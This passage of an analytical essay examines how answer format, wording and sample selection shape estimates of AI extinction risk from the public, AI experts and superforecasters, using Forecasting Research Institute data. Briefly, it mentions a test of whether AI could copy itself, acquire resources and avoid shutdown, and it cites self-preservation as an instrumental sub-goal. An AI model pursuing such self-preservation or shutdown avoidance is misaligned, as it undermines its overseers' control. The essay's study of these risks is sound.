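If the rare examples cause the fall, people who type percentages after reading them should give tiny numbers, and people who give odds after reading about dice should stay near 1 in 50. If the odds format causes it, the results should be the other way round. If both contribute, the answers to both new versions would land somewhere in between. Researchers would need to assign each person at random to only one version, so that an earlier answer can't influence a later one.

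This experiment would show what changes the answers, but not which answers are right. To test accuracy, researchers need rare events with known frequencies. Karger gave the example of asking people in several formats for the chance of being killed by a falling fridge or by lightning, then checking which format's answers are closest to the recorded rates. His collaborator Pavel Atanasov was running a large experiment of this kind in 2024. Some formats had produced more accurate answers among the first few hundred people, but Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. Even if one format clearly proved most accurate for these events, it may not work for an event that has never happened.

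### What other scales have done

Earlier surveys about human extinction from any cause show that the median can vary widely even when the question stays the same. In 2017, Spencer Greenberg ran several surveys about the chance of extinction within 50 years on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents chose from eighteen options, six of them below 1 percent. Two of his samples, each with more than 200 people, answered an identically worded question. The median was 1 percent in one sample and 0.00001 percent in the other, a ratio of 100,000.

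Chance could produce this difference in medians if people were split between a minuscule option and 1 percent or more, with few in between. If 48 percent of one sample and 52 percent of another chose the minuscule option, the medians would fall on opposite sides of the gap. Two samples of 200 often differ by four points through chance. Across all of Greenberg's surveys, the mean and the share of people who put the risk at 50 percent or more both stayed between 11 and 18 percent.

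The institute's follow-up is stronger evidence because it surveyed the same people again. But its ratio of 600,000 shouldn't be treated as a precise measure of the format's effect. The share of people who gave a probability below 1 in 1,000 in each format would be a steadier measure and easier to compare between groups.

Typed percentages have the opposite problem, because people rarely type a number between 0 and 1. In July 2018, an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism asked 395 Americans on Mechanical Turk to type the chance of human extinction within 100 years. Twenty percent typed 0, 12 percent typed 1, and only 4 percent typed anything in between. Someone who believes the chance is 1 in a million but isn't comfortable with decimals has to choose between 0, which means impossible, and 1, which is 10,000 times too high. The median was 5 percent, the same as the graduates gave for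 extinction by 2100 four years later. Typed percentages may therefore give repeatable medians, but those medians aren't necessarily accurate.

In *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and societal responses*, Randle and Eckersley (2015) surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia in 2013, using a scale with no option below 1 in 100. That lowest option was labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled "Slight possibility". On this scale, 24 percent of respondents put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50 percent or more, compared with 13 percent of the Americans who typed a number in 2018. The two surveys also differed in year, countries and recruitment, so the scale may explain only part of the difference.

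A scale with a floor of 1 percent would hide much of the disagreement between groups. On Randle and Eckersley's scale, a superforecaster at the 2022 median of 0.38 percent and an AI expert at 3 percent would probably both tick 1 in 100, despite the eightfold gap between them. A superforecaster who thought the chance was 1 in a billion would tick it too. A survey with this scale could show the public, experts and superforecasters agreeing only because the options were too coarse to record their differences.

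The public may also use particular numbers differently from forecasters. When researchers ask for a percentage, suspiciously many people answer 50, perhaps to say that they don't know. In one experiment, researchers asked a nationally representative Dutch sample for their chances of dying, catching flu and other health events. They randomly assigned people to type a number, mark a line from 0 to 100 percent, or mark a similar line with a magnifier that appeared when they clicked on it. People answered 0, 50 or 100 percent less often on either line than when they typed. Random assignment means that the format caused the difference, and it makes this a stronger design than the institute's follow-up.

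The experiment was about health, not extinction, but a habit of answering 50 would distort a comparison between groups. Imagine a group in which everyone with an opinion thinks the risk is 1 percent, and one person in five has no idea and types 50:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%

Suppose one in five people in a group types 50 to mean "I don't know" and everyone else answers 1 percent. The group's mean would be almost eleven times what it would be if everyone answered 1 percent, but its median would still be 1 percent. If ordinary people type 50 to mean "I don't know" more often than superforecasters do, comparing means will exaggerate how much more worried the public is.

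### Would experts and superforecasters move as much?

In September 2024, Karger said that the institute hadn't yet tried the odds version on experts or superforecasters, but might do so. Nobody appears to have published such a test since. In late 2025, a researcher at the institute said that its current panel, LEAP, includes tests of framing and of how it collects forecasts, and that results would follow.

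An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the format to have a smaller effect in the tournament than among the public, because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are more used to reasoning with probabilities. The employee admitted that the team had considered many framing effects when it designed the tournament but had paid little attention to this one, and that the size of the effect surprised everyone.

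The commenter who blamed the odds format accepted that the effect would be smaller and replied that it could still be enormous. A fall of nearly six orders of magnitude among the public leaves plenty of room for a smaller one. The commenter imagined that switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold. Applying those factors to the 2022 medians for extinction from AI by 2100 gives:

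| | Typed percentage | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 2% | 1 in 30 million (measured) |
| AI experts | 3% | About 1 in 330,000 (imagined) |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | About 1 in 260,000 (imagined) |

In this scenario the experts are no longer more worried than the superforecasters. The gap between them in percentages is only eightfold, so it would vanish if the switch to odds lowered the experts' answers eight times as much as the superforecasters'. The public would be by far the least worried group. The figures are invented, but they show that a safe comparison requires groups that are about equally sensitive to the format, as well as the same format for everyone.

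Some evidence supports the employee's view of superforecasters. In the tournament, several of them typed percentages far below one in a million, so they evidently didn't need odds to express a tiny probability. This is weaker evidence about the people near the middle of the group, who set the median. Someone who typed 0.4 percent might have thought hard about the difference between 0.4 and 0.04, or might have picked a number that felt suitably small.

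Many of the AI experts had probably read or heard other people's estimates in percentages. An expert who remembers 5 percent can write "1 in 20" when asked for odds. Experts' answers would then change less with the format than the public's, as the employee expects, but this could be because they remembered a published number rather than because their estimates were better founded. The way a question is worded can also affect experts' answers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected machines to outdo people decades later when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. That difference came from the wording, so it's only indirect evidence that the answer format would affect experts too.

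Format should matter much less for likelier events. The researcher who mentioned the LEAP tests argued that the "1 in X" result is about measuring very low probabilities and doesn't show that every survey answer is so sensitive to format. That distinction is reasonable, since it is hard to imagine the public or the superforecasters answering 1 in 30 million, in any format, to LEAP's question about an AI disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The public's lower figure on that question is therefore less likely to be an effect of the format than any ranking of the groups on extinction.

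Replacing percentages with odds everywhere wouldn't solve the problem, because "1 in X" works badly for high probabilities. A person who fills in whole numbers can answer 1 in 1 (certainty) or 1 in 2 (50 percent) but nothing in between, so someone who believes the chance is 70 percent would have to write 1 in 1.4. One suggestion to the institute was to have people choose from ranges that each span a factor of ten, then narrow down their answer. This format needs no list of rare events, and a superforecaster and a very worried expert could answer on the same scale. People might still be drawn to the middle of the ranges they saw, so researchers would have to test this format on each group too.

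## How much of the gap disappears when the wording is matched?

In separate surveys, the public's median is about forty times the superforecasters'. In the 2022 study, where both groups answered the same question, it is about five times theirs, so a little over half of the gap disappears on a logarithmic scale. The public's median also goes from three times the experts' to a third below it. However, very little of either change can come from the wording, because the two public samples answered nearly identical questions, and one had a median of 15 percent and the other 2 percent.

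### Measuring the gap

The gap between two groups is the ratio of their medians:

gap = median of group A / median of group B

A ratio of 3 means that A's median is three times B's, and a ratio of 1 means there is no gap. Ratios are awkward to add and subtract, so it helps to take their base-10 logarithms:

log gap = log₁₀(median of A) − log₁₀(median of B)

A log gap of 0 means that A and B have equal medians, 1 means that A's median is ten times B's, and −0.3 means that it is about half of B's. Log gaps can be added across groups. In 2022, the log gap was −0.18 between the public and the AI experts and 0.90 between the AI experts and the superforecasters, so it was 0.72 between the public and the superforecasters.

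| Public compared with | Medians | Gap | Log gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, separate surveys | 15% and 5% | 3.0 | 0.48 |
| AI experts, same question | 2% and 3% | 0.67 | −0.18 |
| Superforecasters, separate surveys | 15% and 0.38% | 39 | 1.60 |
| Superforecasters, same question | 2% and 0.38% | 5.3 | 0.72 |

The gap with superforecasters shrinks by 55 percent on a log scale (1 − 0.72 / 1.60) and by 89 percent in percentage points, from 14.6 to 1.6. The log scale is the better measure here, because a difference of 1.6 points sounds trivial even though one group's median is still five times the other's.

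### Changing one number at a time

Switching from the separate surveys to the 2022 study replaces both the public's figure and the experts' figure. Replacing one at a time shows where the change in the gap comes from.

| Public's median divided by experts' | AI researchers, 2023 (5%) | Tournament AI experts, 2022 (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2023 (15%) | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| College graduates, 2022 (2%) | 0.40 | 0.67 |

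The ratio rises from 3 to 5 when the tournament experts, who answered about extinction by 2100, replace the researchers. Matching the experts' question to the public's therefore widens the gap. The ratio falls below 1 only when the graduates replace the American adults.

In base-10 logarithms, the public's lower figure reduces the gap with experts by 0.88 and the experts' lower figure adds back 0.22, for a net fall of about 0.65. The superforecasters' figure is 0.38 percent in both comparisons, so the fall from 39 to 5 in the ratio of the public's figure to theirs comes entirely from the change in the public's figure.

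The graduates answered the same question that Rethink Priorities asked, except that theirs also counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. That addition should, if anything, raise the answers slightly. It is hard to see how it could cut them from 15 to 2, unless the threshold made people think harder about what extinction means.

A large fall in the median doesn't require an equally large change in opinion. Half of the graduates answered 2 percent or less, and half of American adults 15 percent or less. If, say, a fifth of the adults gave answers between 2 and 15 percent, then about 70 percent of them were above 2 percent, compared with 50 percent of the graduates. That difference is real, but it looks far smaller than the 7.5-fold difference between the medians.

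The result also depends on which poll represents the public. In Public First's March 2023 poll, the American median was about 1 percent, a fifth of the researchers' figure for the next 100 years. Compared with that poll, the 2022 study would appear to raise the public's estimate from 0.2 to 0.67 times the experts', and from 2.6 to 5.3 times the superforecasters'. Other lay samples have given still higher answers, such as the median of 50 percent in the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed before the talk. Lay medians therefore range from 1 to 50 percent, a fifty-fold difference that exceeds the forty-fold gap between the public and superforecasters.

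### How firm is the matched gap?

The experts' median of 3 percent comes from only 29 people. In a random sample of that size, the true median lies between the tenth-lowest and twentieth-lowest answers about 94 percent of the time. Two experts gave extremely low answers, and the other 27 were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 percent to near certainty. If that spread were exactly even, the tenth-lowest answer would be about 0.6 percent and the twentieth-lowest about 9 percent. The public's 2 percent could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth of the experts' true median to three times it, so it is uncertain which group's median is higher.

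The size of the gap also depends on the deadline, even though all three groups answered with the same deadlines.

| Deadline | Public / AI experts | Log gap | Public / superforecasters | Log gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.05 | −1.30 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2050 | 0.91 | −0.04 | 33 | 1.52 |
| 2100 | 0.67 | −0.18 | 5.3 | 0.72 |

For 2050, the public's median was 33 times the superforecasters', almost as large a gap as in the separate surveys. Matching the wording looks effective only for 2100, where the gap was about fivefold.

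### What else changed

The separate surveys and the 2022 study differed in at least seven ways besides the wording of the question put to the public. Some of these differences should have lowered the public's figure relative to the experts', and others should have raised it.

| Change from separate surveys to the 2022 study | Likely effect on public / experts | Can existing data bound it? |
|---|---|---|
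| Public: American adults to college graduates | Lower | Only loosely |
| Public: June 2023 to 2022 | Lower | No |
| Public: questionnaire no longer includes the statement on extinction | Lower | No |
| Experts: conference authors to tournament specialists | Unclear | No |
| Experts: disempowerment no longer counts | Higher | Direction only |
| Experts: no deadline to 2100 | Higher | Yes, up to about 1.7 times |
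| Experts: 2023 to 2022 | Little or none | Yes, about a quarter either way |

The deadline is the easiest to bound. In the random test by Grace and colleagues, a 100-year limit left the researchers' median unchanged and, allowing for chance, probably reduced the mean by somewhere between nothing and 24 percent. But 2100 was only 77 years away. If researchers spread the century's risk evenly, stopping in 2100 would remove another 23 percent of it. With the largest plausible reduction, the researchers' 5 percent would become:

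5% × 0.76 × 0.77 ≈ 2.9%

The deadline alone could explain why the tournament experts gave 3 percent instead of 5 percent, though the median did not change in the random test, which suggests the deadline has a smaller effect.

Counting only extinction should also lower the experts' answers, though by an unknown amount. If researchers and tournament experts held the same views and the deadline had no effect, disempowerment without extinction would make up about two-fifths of the researchers' figure ((5 − 3) / 5). But the tournament may have recruited more worried specialists, in which case counting only extinction could lower the answers by more than this.

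The survey date makes little difference to the researchers' answers. Grace and colleagues ran their earlier survey from 12 June to 3 August 2022, during the tournament, and the answers to the general question were almost the same as in 2023. But with only 149 answers in 2022, the true figure could have risen or fallen by about a quarter.

The effect of the survey date is harder to assess for the public because no pollster asked Americans the same probability question before and after the release of ChatGPT. Rethink Priorities compared everyday worry about AI in April and June 2023 and estimated a 52 percent chance that a random adult in June was more worried than one in April, where 50 percent would mean no change. But that comparison covers only seven weeks, all after ChatGPT had become famous. Since more Americans named AI as a likely cause of extinction after 2022, the public would probably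 have given a lower probability in 2022 than in June 2023.

The difference between graduates and the rest of the population could account for the fall from 15 to 2 percent, but only if opinion were very sharply divided by education. Suppose a third of American adults have degrees and would have answered as the 2022 graduates did. At most half of those adults would then give at least 15 percent. For the national median to be 15 percent, between 50 and 75 percent of adults without degrees would have to give at least 15 percent. Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey of British adults found no clear link between education and naming AI among the most likely causes of extinction. This is only weak evidence against such a divide, because naming a cause is different from estimating its probability.

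### Beside the format effect

Researchers can measure how much a question's design changes answers by giving different versions to the same people or to random halves of one group. They can then compare these changes with the gaps between groups.

| Who answered | What changed in the question | Medians | Ratio | Log change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates, 2022 | Percentage instead of odds with examples | 1 in 30 million and 2% | 600,000 | 5.78 |
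| LEAP experts, 2026 | Rapid instead of slow AI progress | 2% and 10% | 5 | 0.70 |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe instead of extinction | 3% and 12% | 4 | 0.60 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control AI named as the cause | 5% and 10% | 2 | 0.30 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 100-year deadline added | 5% and 5% | 1 | 0 |

The largest log gap between any two groups for extinction by 2100 was 0.90, between the AI experts and the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute moved the median expert's forecast of an AI catastrophe almost that far by changing only the assumed pace of AI progress. That changed the event people were forecasting, so a consistent person should answer differently. The biggest ratio between any two groups at any deadline was 200, between the AI experts and the superforecasters for 2030. Switching between odds and percentages had an effect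 3,000 times as large as that ratio, without changing the event.

If the format affected every group equally, it would subtract 5.78 from the logarithm of each median and cancel out of the gap. Only a difference between the groups' reactions changes the gap:

change in log gap = format effect in group A − format effect in group B

Grace and colleagues think AI researchers are unlikely to give radically lower numbers after seeing examples of rare events, because respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher ones. This argument is weak because people who already worry about AI may spend more time thinking about it, which would produce the same pattern whether or not seeing such examples affects their answers.

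Asking for percentages might also make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. In *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, an online discussion of how to ask about rare events, a commenter suspects that people who believe a chance is 0.000001 percent will often say 0.001 percent, and that the opposite mistake is much rarer. Someone who believes 5 percent doesn't have this problem. If the commenter is right, asking people to type a percentage inflates the estimates of the least worried people most. Because a few superforecasters gave tiny numbers, the true gap between superforecasters and experts could then be larger than the 2022 medians suggest.

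### A design that would settle it

One experiment run in all three groups at the same time could measure both effects. Within each group, each person would answer one of four versions of the question, assigned at random. Each version would combine one of two wordings (extinction by 2100, or extinction or permanent disempowerment with no deadline) with one of two formats (a typed percentage, or "1 in X" with examples). Grace and colleagues already randomise wording among researchers, but a survey of researchers alone can't show whether the public would react the same way.

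The estimate for each feature is the difference in log gaps between the arms of the experiment, the sets of people who received different versions:

difference = log gap in one arm − log gap in the other arm

Everything that makes the groups different but stays the same across arms, such as their age, education or general pessimism, cancels out in this subtraction. Here is an example in which every number is invented, with answers in odds converted to percentages:

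| Invented medians | Extinction, percentage | Extinction, odds | Extinction or disempowerment, percentage | Extinction or disempowerment, odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 6% | 0.006% | 9% | 0.009% |
| Experts | 3% | 0.3% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.6% | 0.06% |

On the extinction question, the invented public's median is twice the experts' in percentages, a log gap of 0.30. In odds it is a fiftieth of the experts', a log gap of −1.70. The difference is:

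−1.70 − 0.30 = −2.00

Asking for odds lowered the public's answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of only 10, so the format changed the ratio between the two groups' answers by a factor of 100. The format did not affect the comparison between experts and superforecasters, whose log gap is 1.00 in both formats.

The wording matters much less in this example. With percentages, the log gap between the public and the experts is 0.30 for extinction and 0.18 for extinction or disempowerment, a difference of 0.12. But a journalist who compared a poll about extinction with a survey about extinction or disempowerment would find 6 percent in both and conclude that the public and experts agree. If both questions were about extinction, the public's median would be twice the experts'. This change comes entirely from the experts' median falling from 6 to 3 percent when the wording changes,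 so it could be measured without surveying the public.

Would LEAP's panel be large enough? To compare formats, researchers could combine the two wordings, which would leave about 170 experts, 30 superforecasters and 700 members of the public in each arm. Suppose everyone took part and answers within each group had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The standard error of a median is then about 1.25 / √n, and the standard errors of the differences in log gaps are:

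- Public and experts: 1.25 × √(2/700 + 2/170) ≈ 0.15
- Public and superforecasters: 1.25 × √(2/700 + 2/30) ≈ 0.33

An effect needs to be about twice its standard error to be distinguishable from chance. The experiment could therefore detect a format that changed the ratio between the public and experts by a factor of 2, but the ratio between the public and superforecasters would have to change by a factor of nearly 5. The real threshold for superforecasters would be higher, because their answers about AI are more spread out than this calculation assumes.

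Recruiting many more superforecasters would be difficult, but because the panel is surveyed repeatedly, researchers could give each superforecaster the other format several months later, with the order chosen at random, and compare each person's two answers. This would remove much of the variation between people. Some superforecasters would remember their earlier number and convert it to the new format, so the analysis should also report the first answers separately.

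## What explains the differences that remain?

AI experts and superforecasters gave different answers even when asked the same question. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. The organisers may have recruited unusually worried experts, or the two groups may never have properly taken in each other's arguments. The superforecasters may also be better at forecasting, as their past accuracy and their skill at predicting other participants' answers might suggest.

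### Who took part

The organisers acknowledge in the tournament report that their expert sample drew heavily on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. About 42 percent of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. The experts had also worked more on existential risk, with 44 percent spending over 200 hours on related causes in the previous year, compared with 11 percent of superforecasters.

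How much could this have raised the experts' median? The 42 percent covers all 80 experts, only 32 of whom were AI specialists, but suppose it also holds for the 29 who answered the question about 2100. About 12 of them would then have attended a meetup. In the most extreme case, those 12 gave the 12 highest answers, and the median of the other 17 is the ninth-lowest answer overall. Two experts gave extremely low answers. If the other 27 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100 percent, the ninth-lowest answer would be:

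10^(−1 + 3 × 6/26) ≈ 0.5%

That is barely above the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. But if going to meetups were unrelated to people's opinions, leaving those 12 out would keep the median near 3 percent. Selection could therefore explain anywhere from almost none to almost all of the gap. Even a strong link between meetups and worry wouldn't show that the experts were wrong, since some may have gone because they had studied AI and found it alarming.

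Experts also dropped out more often. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives dropout rates of 51 percent for experts and 19 percent for superforecasters. These agree with the numbers who finished all four stages, 39 experts and 72 superforecasters, which appear in *Deep Analysis*, an unverified AI-written comparison of two versions of the tournament paper:

- Experts: 1 − 39/80 ≈ 51%
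- Superforecasters: 1 − 72/89 ≈ 19%

The published data still include forecasts from people who dropped out, though. They contain 88 superforecasters' answers on extinction from AI by 2100, so if only 72 finished, at least 16 of those answers came from people who left early. The dropout rates are therefore more useful for judging the debate, which many experts left before it ended, than for judging the medians.

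The commenter also suggests that the experts who signed up may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. Superforecasters already enjoy forecasting tournaments, but spending months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is a strange decision for an academic. To test this theory, the commenter proposes inviting university staff and doctoral students who work on unrelated subjects to join a tournament. If they also gave high estimates, willingness to take part would explain the experts' estimates better than knowledge of AI.

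Experts' answers depend a great deal on which specialists a researcher invites. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those contacted. Respondents rated their agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 to 5. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. There were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme with which Field was affiliated, but the difference is large.

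Field also found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Among all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. Perhaps people start to worry when they learn the arguments, in which case sceptics' low estimates partly reflect ignorance. Or perhaps people who already worry are more likely to read about AI safety. We can't tell which is true from a single survey, but researchers can ask sceptics to study the arguments and see whether they change their minds.

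### What debate did to the gap

Four months of debate in the tournament hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed and knew that nobody could soon prove them wrong about 2100. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

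Some participants blamed the format instead. One wrote that people had already been working for months when the experts and superforecasters met, and that by then nobody had to post in the forum. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by the time the feedback came.

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration in which 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI worked together for eight weeks to find out why. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts, found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Because the organisers chose people with opposing views, the gap between these groups is much larger than the gap in the tournament and doesn't represent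 a typical disagreement.

They forecast an "existential catastrophe", which meant extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
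| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |

The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' median at the start and still 167 times at the end. Persuasion accounted for little of this narrowing. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

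The sceptics studied the arguments, working a median of 80 hours, and each group could summarise the other's case well. This is strong evidence against the idea that sceptics would worry if they knew more. The concerned participants worked far fewer hours, so the project provides less evidence about whether more effort would have changed their views. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said he didn't think there was any evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

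The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, a reduction of about 5 percent.

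The sceptics' forecasts show why even a good crux does so little. They gave such a finding about a 1 percent chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. For their forecasts to be consistent, their estimate without the finding, x, must satisfy:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%, so x ≈ 0.091%

A sceptic expected, with 99 percent confidence, to lower their estimate from 0.1 to 0.091 percent. Only an event the sceptics considered very unlikely could change their minds substantially. The two groups might also respond differently to the same evidence, because the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power.

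The institute attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in long-term expectations and worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from what has happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The two groups also disagreed about how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

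Karger's main lesson, that both groups are worried but disagree about when the danger will come, is only partly established. The groups came close to agreement, at 30 and 40 percent, when the institute both extended the deadline from 2100 to 1,000 years and broadened the outcome to include the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being. A sceptic might expect AI to make people miserable but never to wipe them out. To find out how much of the agreement comes from the longer deadline, researchers would need to ask about the narrow outcome over 1,000 years and the broad one by 2100. The dates of 2045 and 2450 are better evidence for Karger's view, because both groups answered the same question about timing.

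### Accuracy on questions with known answers

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's questions were known, on subjects including AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The most and least accurate groups of tournament participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The college graduates scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile. They weren't necessarily worse at forecasting, since they hadn't had months to prepare.

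Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probabilities each group assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
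| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

To see how strongly these results favour the experts, divide their probability by the superforecasters' for each outcome. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios:

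2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

The results would then favour the experts' view of AI progress by 65 to 1. But anyone who expected rapid progress on one test would expect it on the others, so the four outcomes are far from independent. If they counted as a single piece of evidence, the factor would be between 2 and 4.

On climate technology, the experts made larger errors than the superforecasters. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and this happened to make them less wrong about AI.

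The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of any long-term risk, so nobody can use the accuracy scores to choose between the extinction estimates of 0.38 and 3 percent. Participants' scores were so similar that a link would be hard to detect, so forecasting skill may still matter for long-run questions.

There is also a deeper problem. Individual forecasters did worse than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so it usually paid to expect continuity. Extinction would be the most extreme possible break in continuity. Imagine two people who live below a dam. One thinks it has a 1 in 200 chance of bursting each year and the other thinks 1 in 20,000. After three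 years without a burst, the evidence favours the second person by a factor of only:

0.99995³ / 0.995³ ≈ 1.015

Two forecasters could both have excellent records even if one thinks the danger is 100 times as great as the other does. According to *Improving judgments of existential risk*, an essay on forecasting tournaments, the original kind of tournament works well for short-run events that people can verify, but long-term debates stall because people lack reliable ways to weigh competing claims.

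The results on AI progress are relevant to only part of the disagreement about extinction. In the 2023 collaboration, both sides gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. A sceptic could therefore accept that progress is faster than expected and still think extinction very unlikely. But faster progress makes it harder to defend the sceptics' median estimate of 2450 for when AI will displace humans as the main force in the world.

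The next set of results is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of 9. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99 / 0.91).

### Predicting what others would say

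Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates, and the difference was large among AI experts. The fifth of AI experts who were best at this, only about six people, gave a median of 0.08 percent for extinction from AI by 2050, compared with 1.1 percent for all AI experts. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the figures were 3 percent and 12 percent.

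Predicting what others think requires understanding views one doesn't share, and some earlier research suggests that people who do it well are also more accurate about events in the near future. If the same holds for distant events, the lower estimates deserve more weight. But then the participants who were more accurate on the 38 questions should also have given lower estimates of long-term risk, and they didn't.

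People may also assume that others think as they do. An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent would then guess too high for everyone else, while one who puts it at 0.5 percent would guess the superforecasters' median almost exactly. The second expert would score better without knowing any more about AI. This explanation fits Karger and colleagues' finding that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated others' forecasts.

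The tendency to assume that others think as you do explains the superforecasters' results less well. If it were the only factor, those who best predicted their peers' estimates should have been near the group's median of 0.38 percent. But the median estimate among the top fifth of predictors was 0.088 percent. Something else must have linked low estimates with good predictions, perhaps general judgment or just more time spent with other superforecasters.

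### Whose median deserves weight?

The best argument for trusting the superforecasters is that they earned their title on questions with verifiable answers, regardless of their views on AI. The organisers recruited the experts for their work on these risks, so they may have selected for worry as well as knowledge. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) uses the tournament's forecasts to study engineered pandemics and leans towards the superforecasters' estimates. His answer to whether faster scientific progress is desirable depends largely on which group's estimates he uses. He calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, the experts' figures count against speeding up science if the future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. Someone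 using the superforecasters' figures would have to value the distant future enormously to reach the same conclusion.

The superforecasters' record may not carry over to AI, however. On questions about AI progress, they gave the actual outcomes less than half the probability that the experts did. A commenter on the tournament announcement points out that Samotsvety, a forecasting group, and the Metaculus website both did very well in a 2023 forecasting contest and give higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The commenter concedes that this is a small sample, and that people with higher estimates are more likely to notice such examples.

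The AI experts' main advantage is that they know the subject and forecast AI progress more accurately. Past frequencies may also be a poor guide to an unprecedented technology, making detailed understanding more important. But knowing how AI works isn't enough to judge whether it could kill everyone on Earth, which also depends on weapons, governments and how people would fight back. Their 3 percent estimate also comes from a small sample, so it is less trustworthy than a similar figure from a large group of researchers recruited without regard to their interest in extinction.

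The public's median is the least credible forecast. The graduates were much less accurate on the 38 questions, and their estimate of extinction from AI fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million when the institute asked for odds. But they weren't drawn from a small community whose members read and discuss one another's estimates, so their errors are less likely to come from groupthink. Public opinion also matters for deciding how much risk a society should accept, but that is a question about values, and an estimate of the probability isn't correct just because most people believe it.

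A reader who can't decide between the experts and superforecasters doesn't have to choose one. If w is the reader's confidence that the experts' number is the right one, and the superforecasters' number is right otherwise, the combined probability is:

w × 3% + (1 − w) × 0.38%

With equal confidence in both, this gives 1.7 percent. Someone 90 percent confident in the superforecasters should still answer 0.64 percent, because the 10 percent chance that the experts are right adds almost as much to the total as the superforecasters' estimate does.
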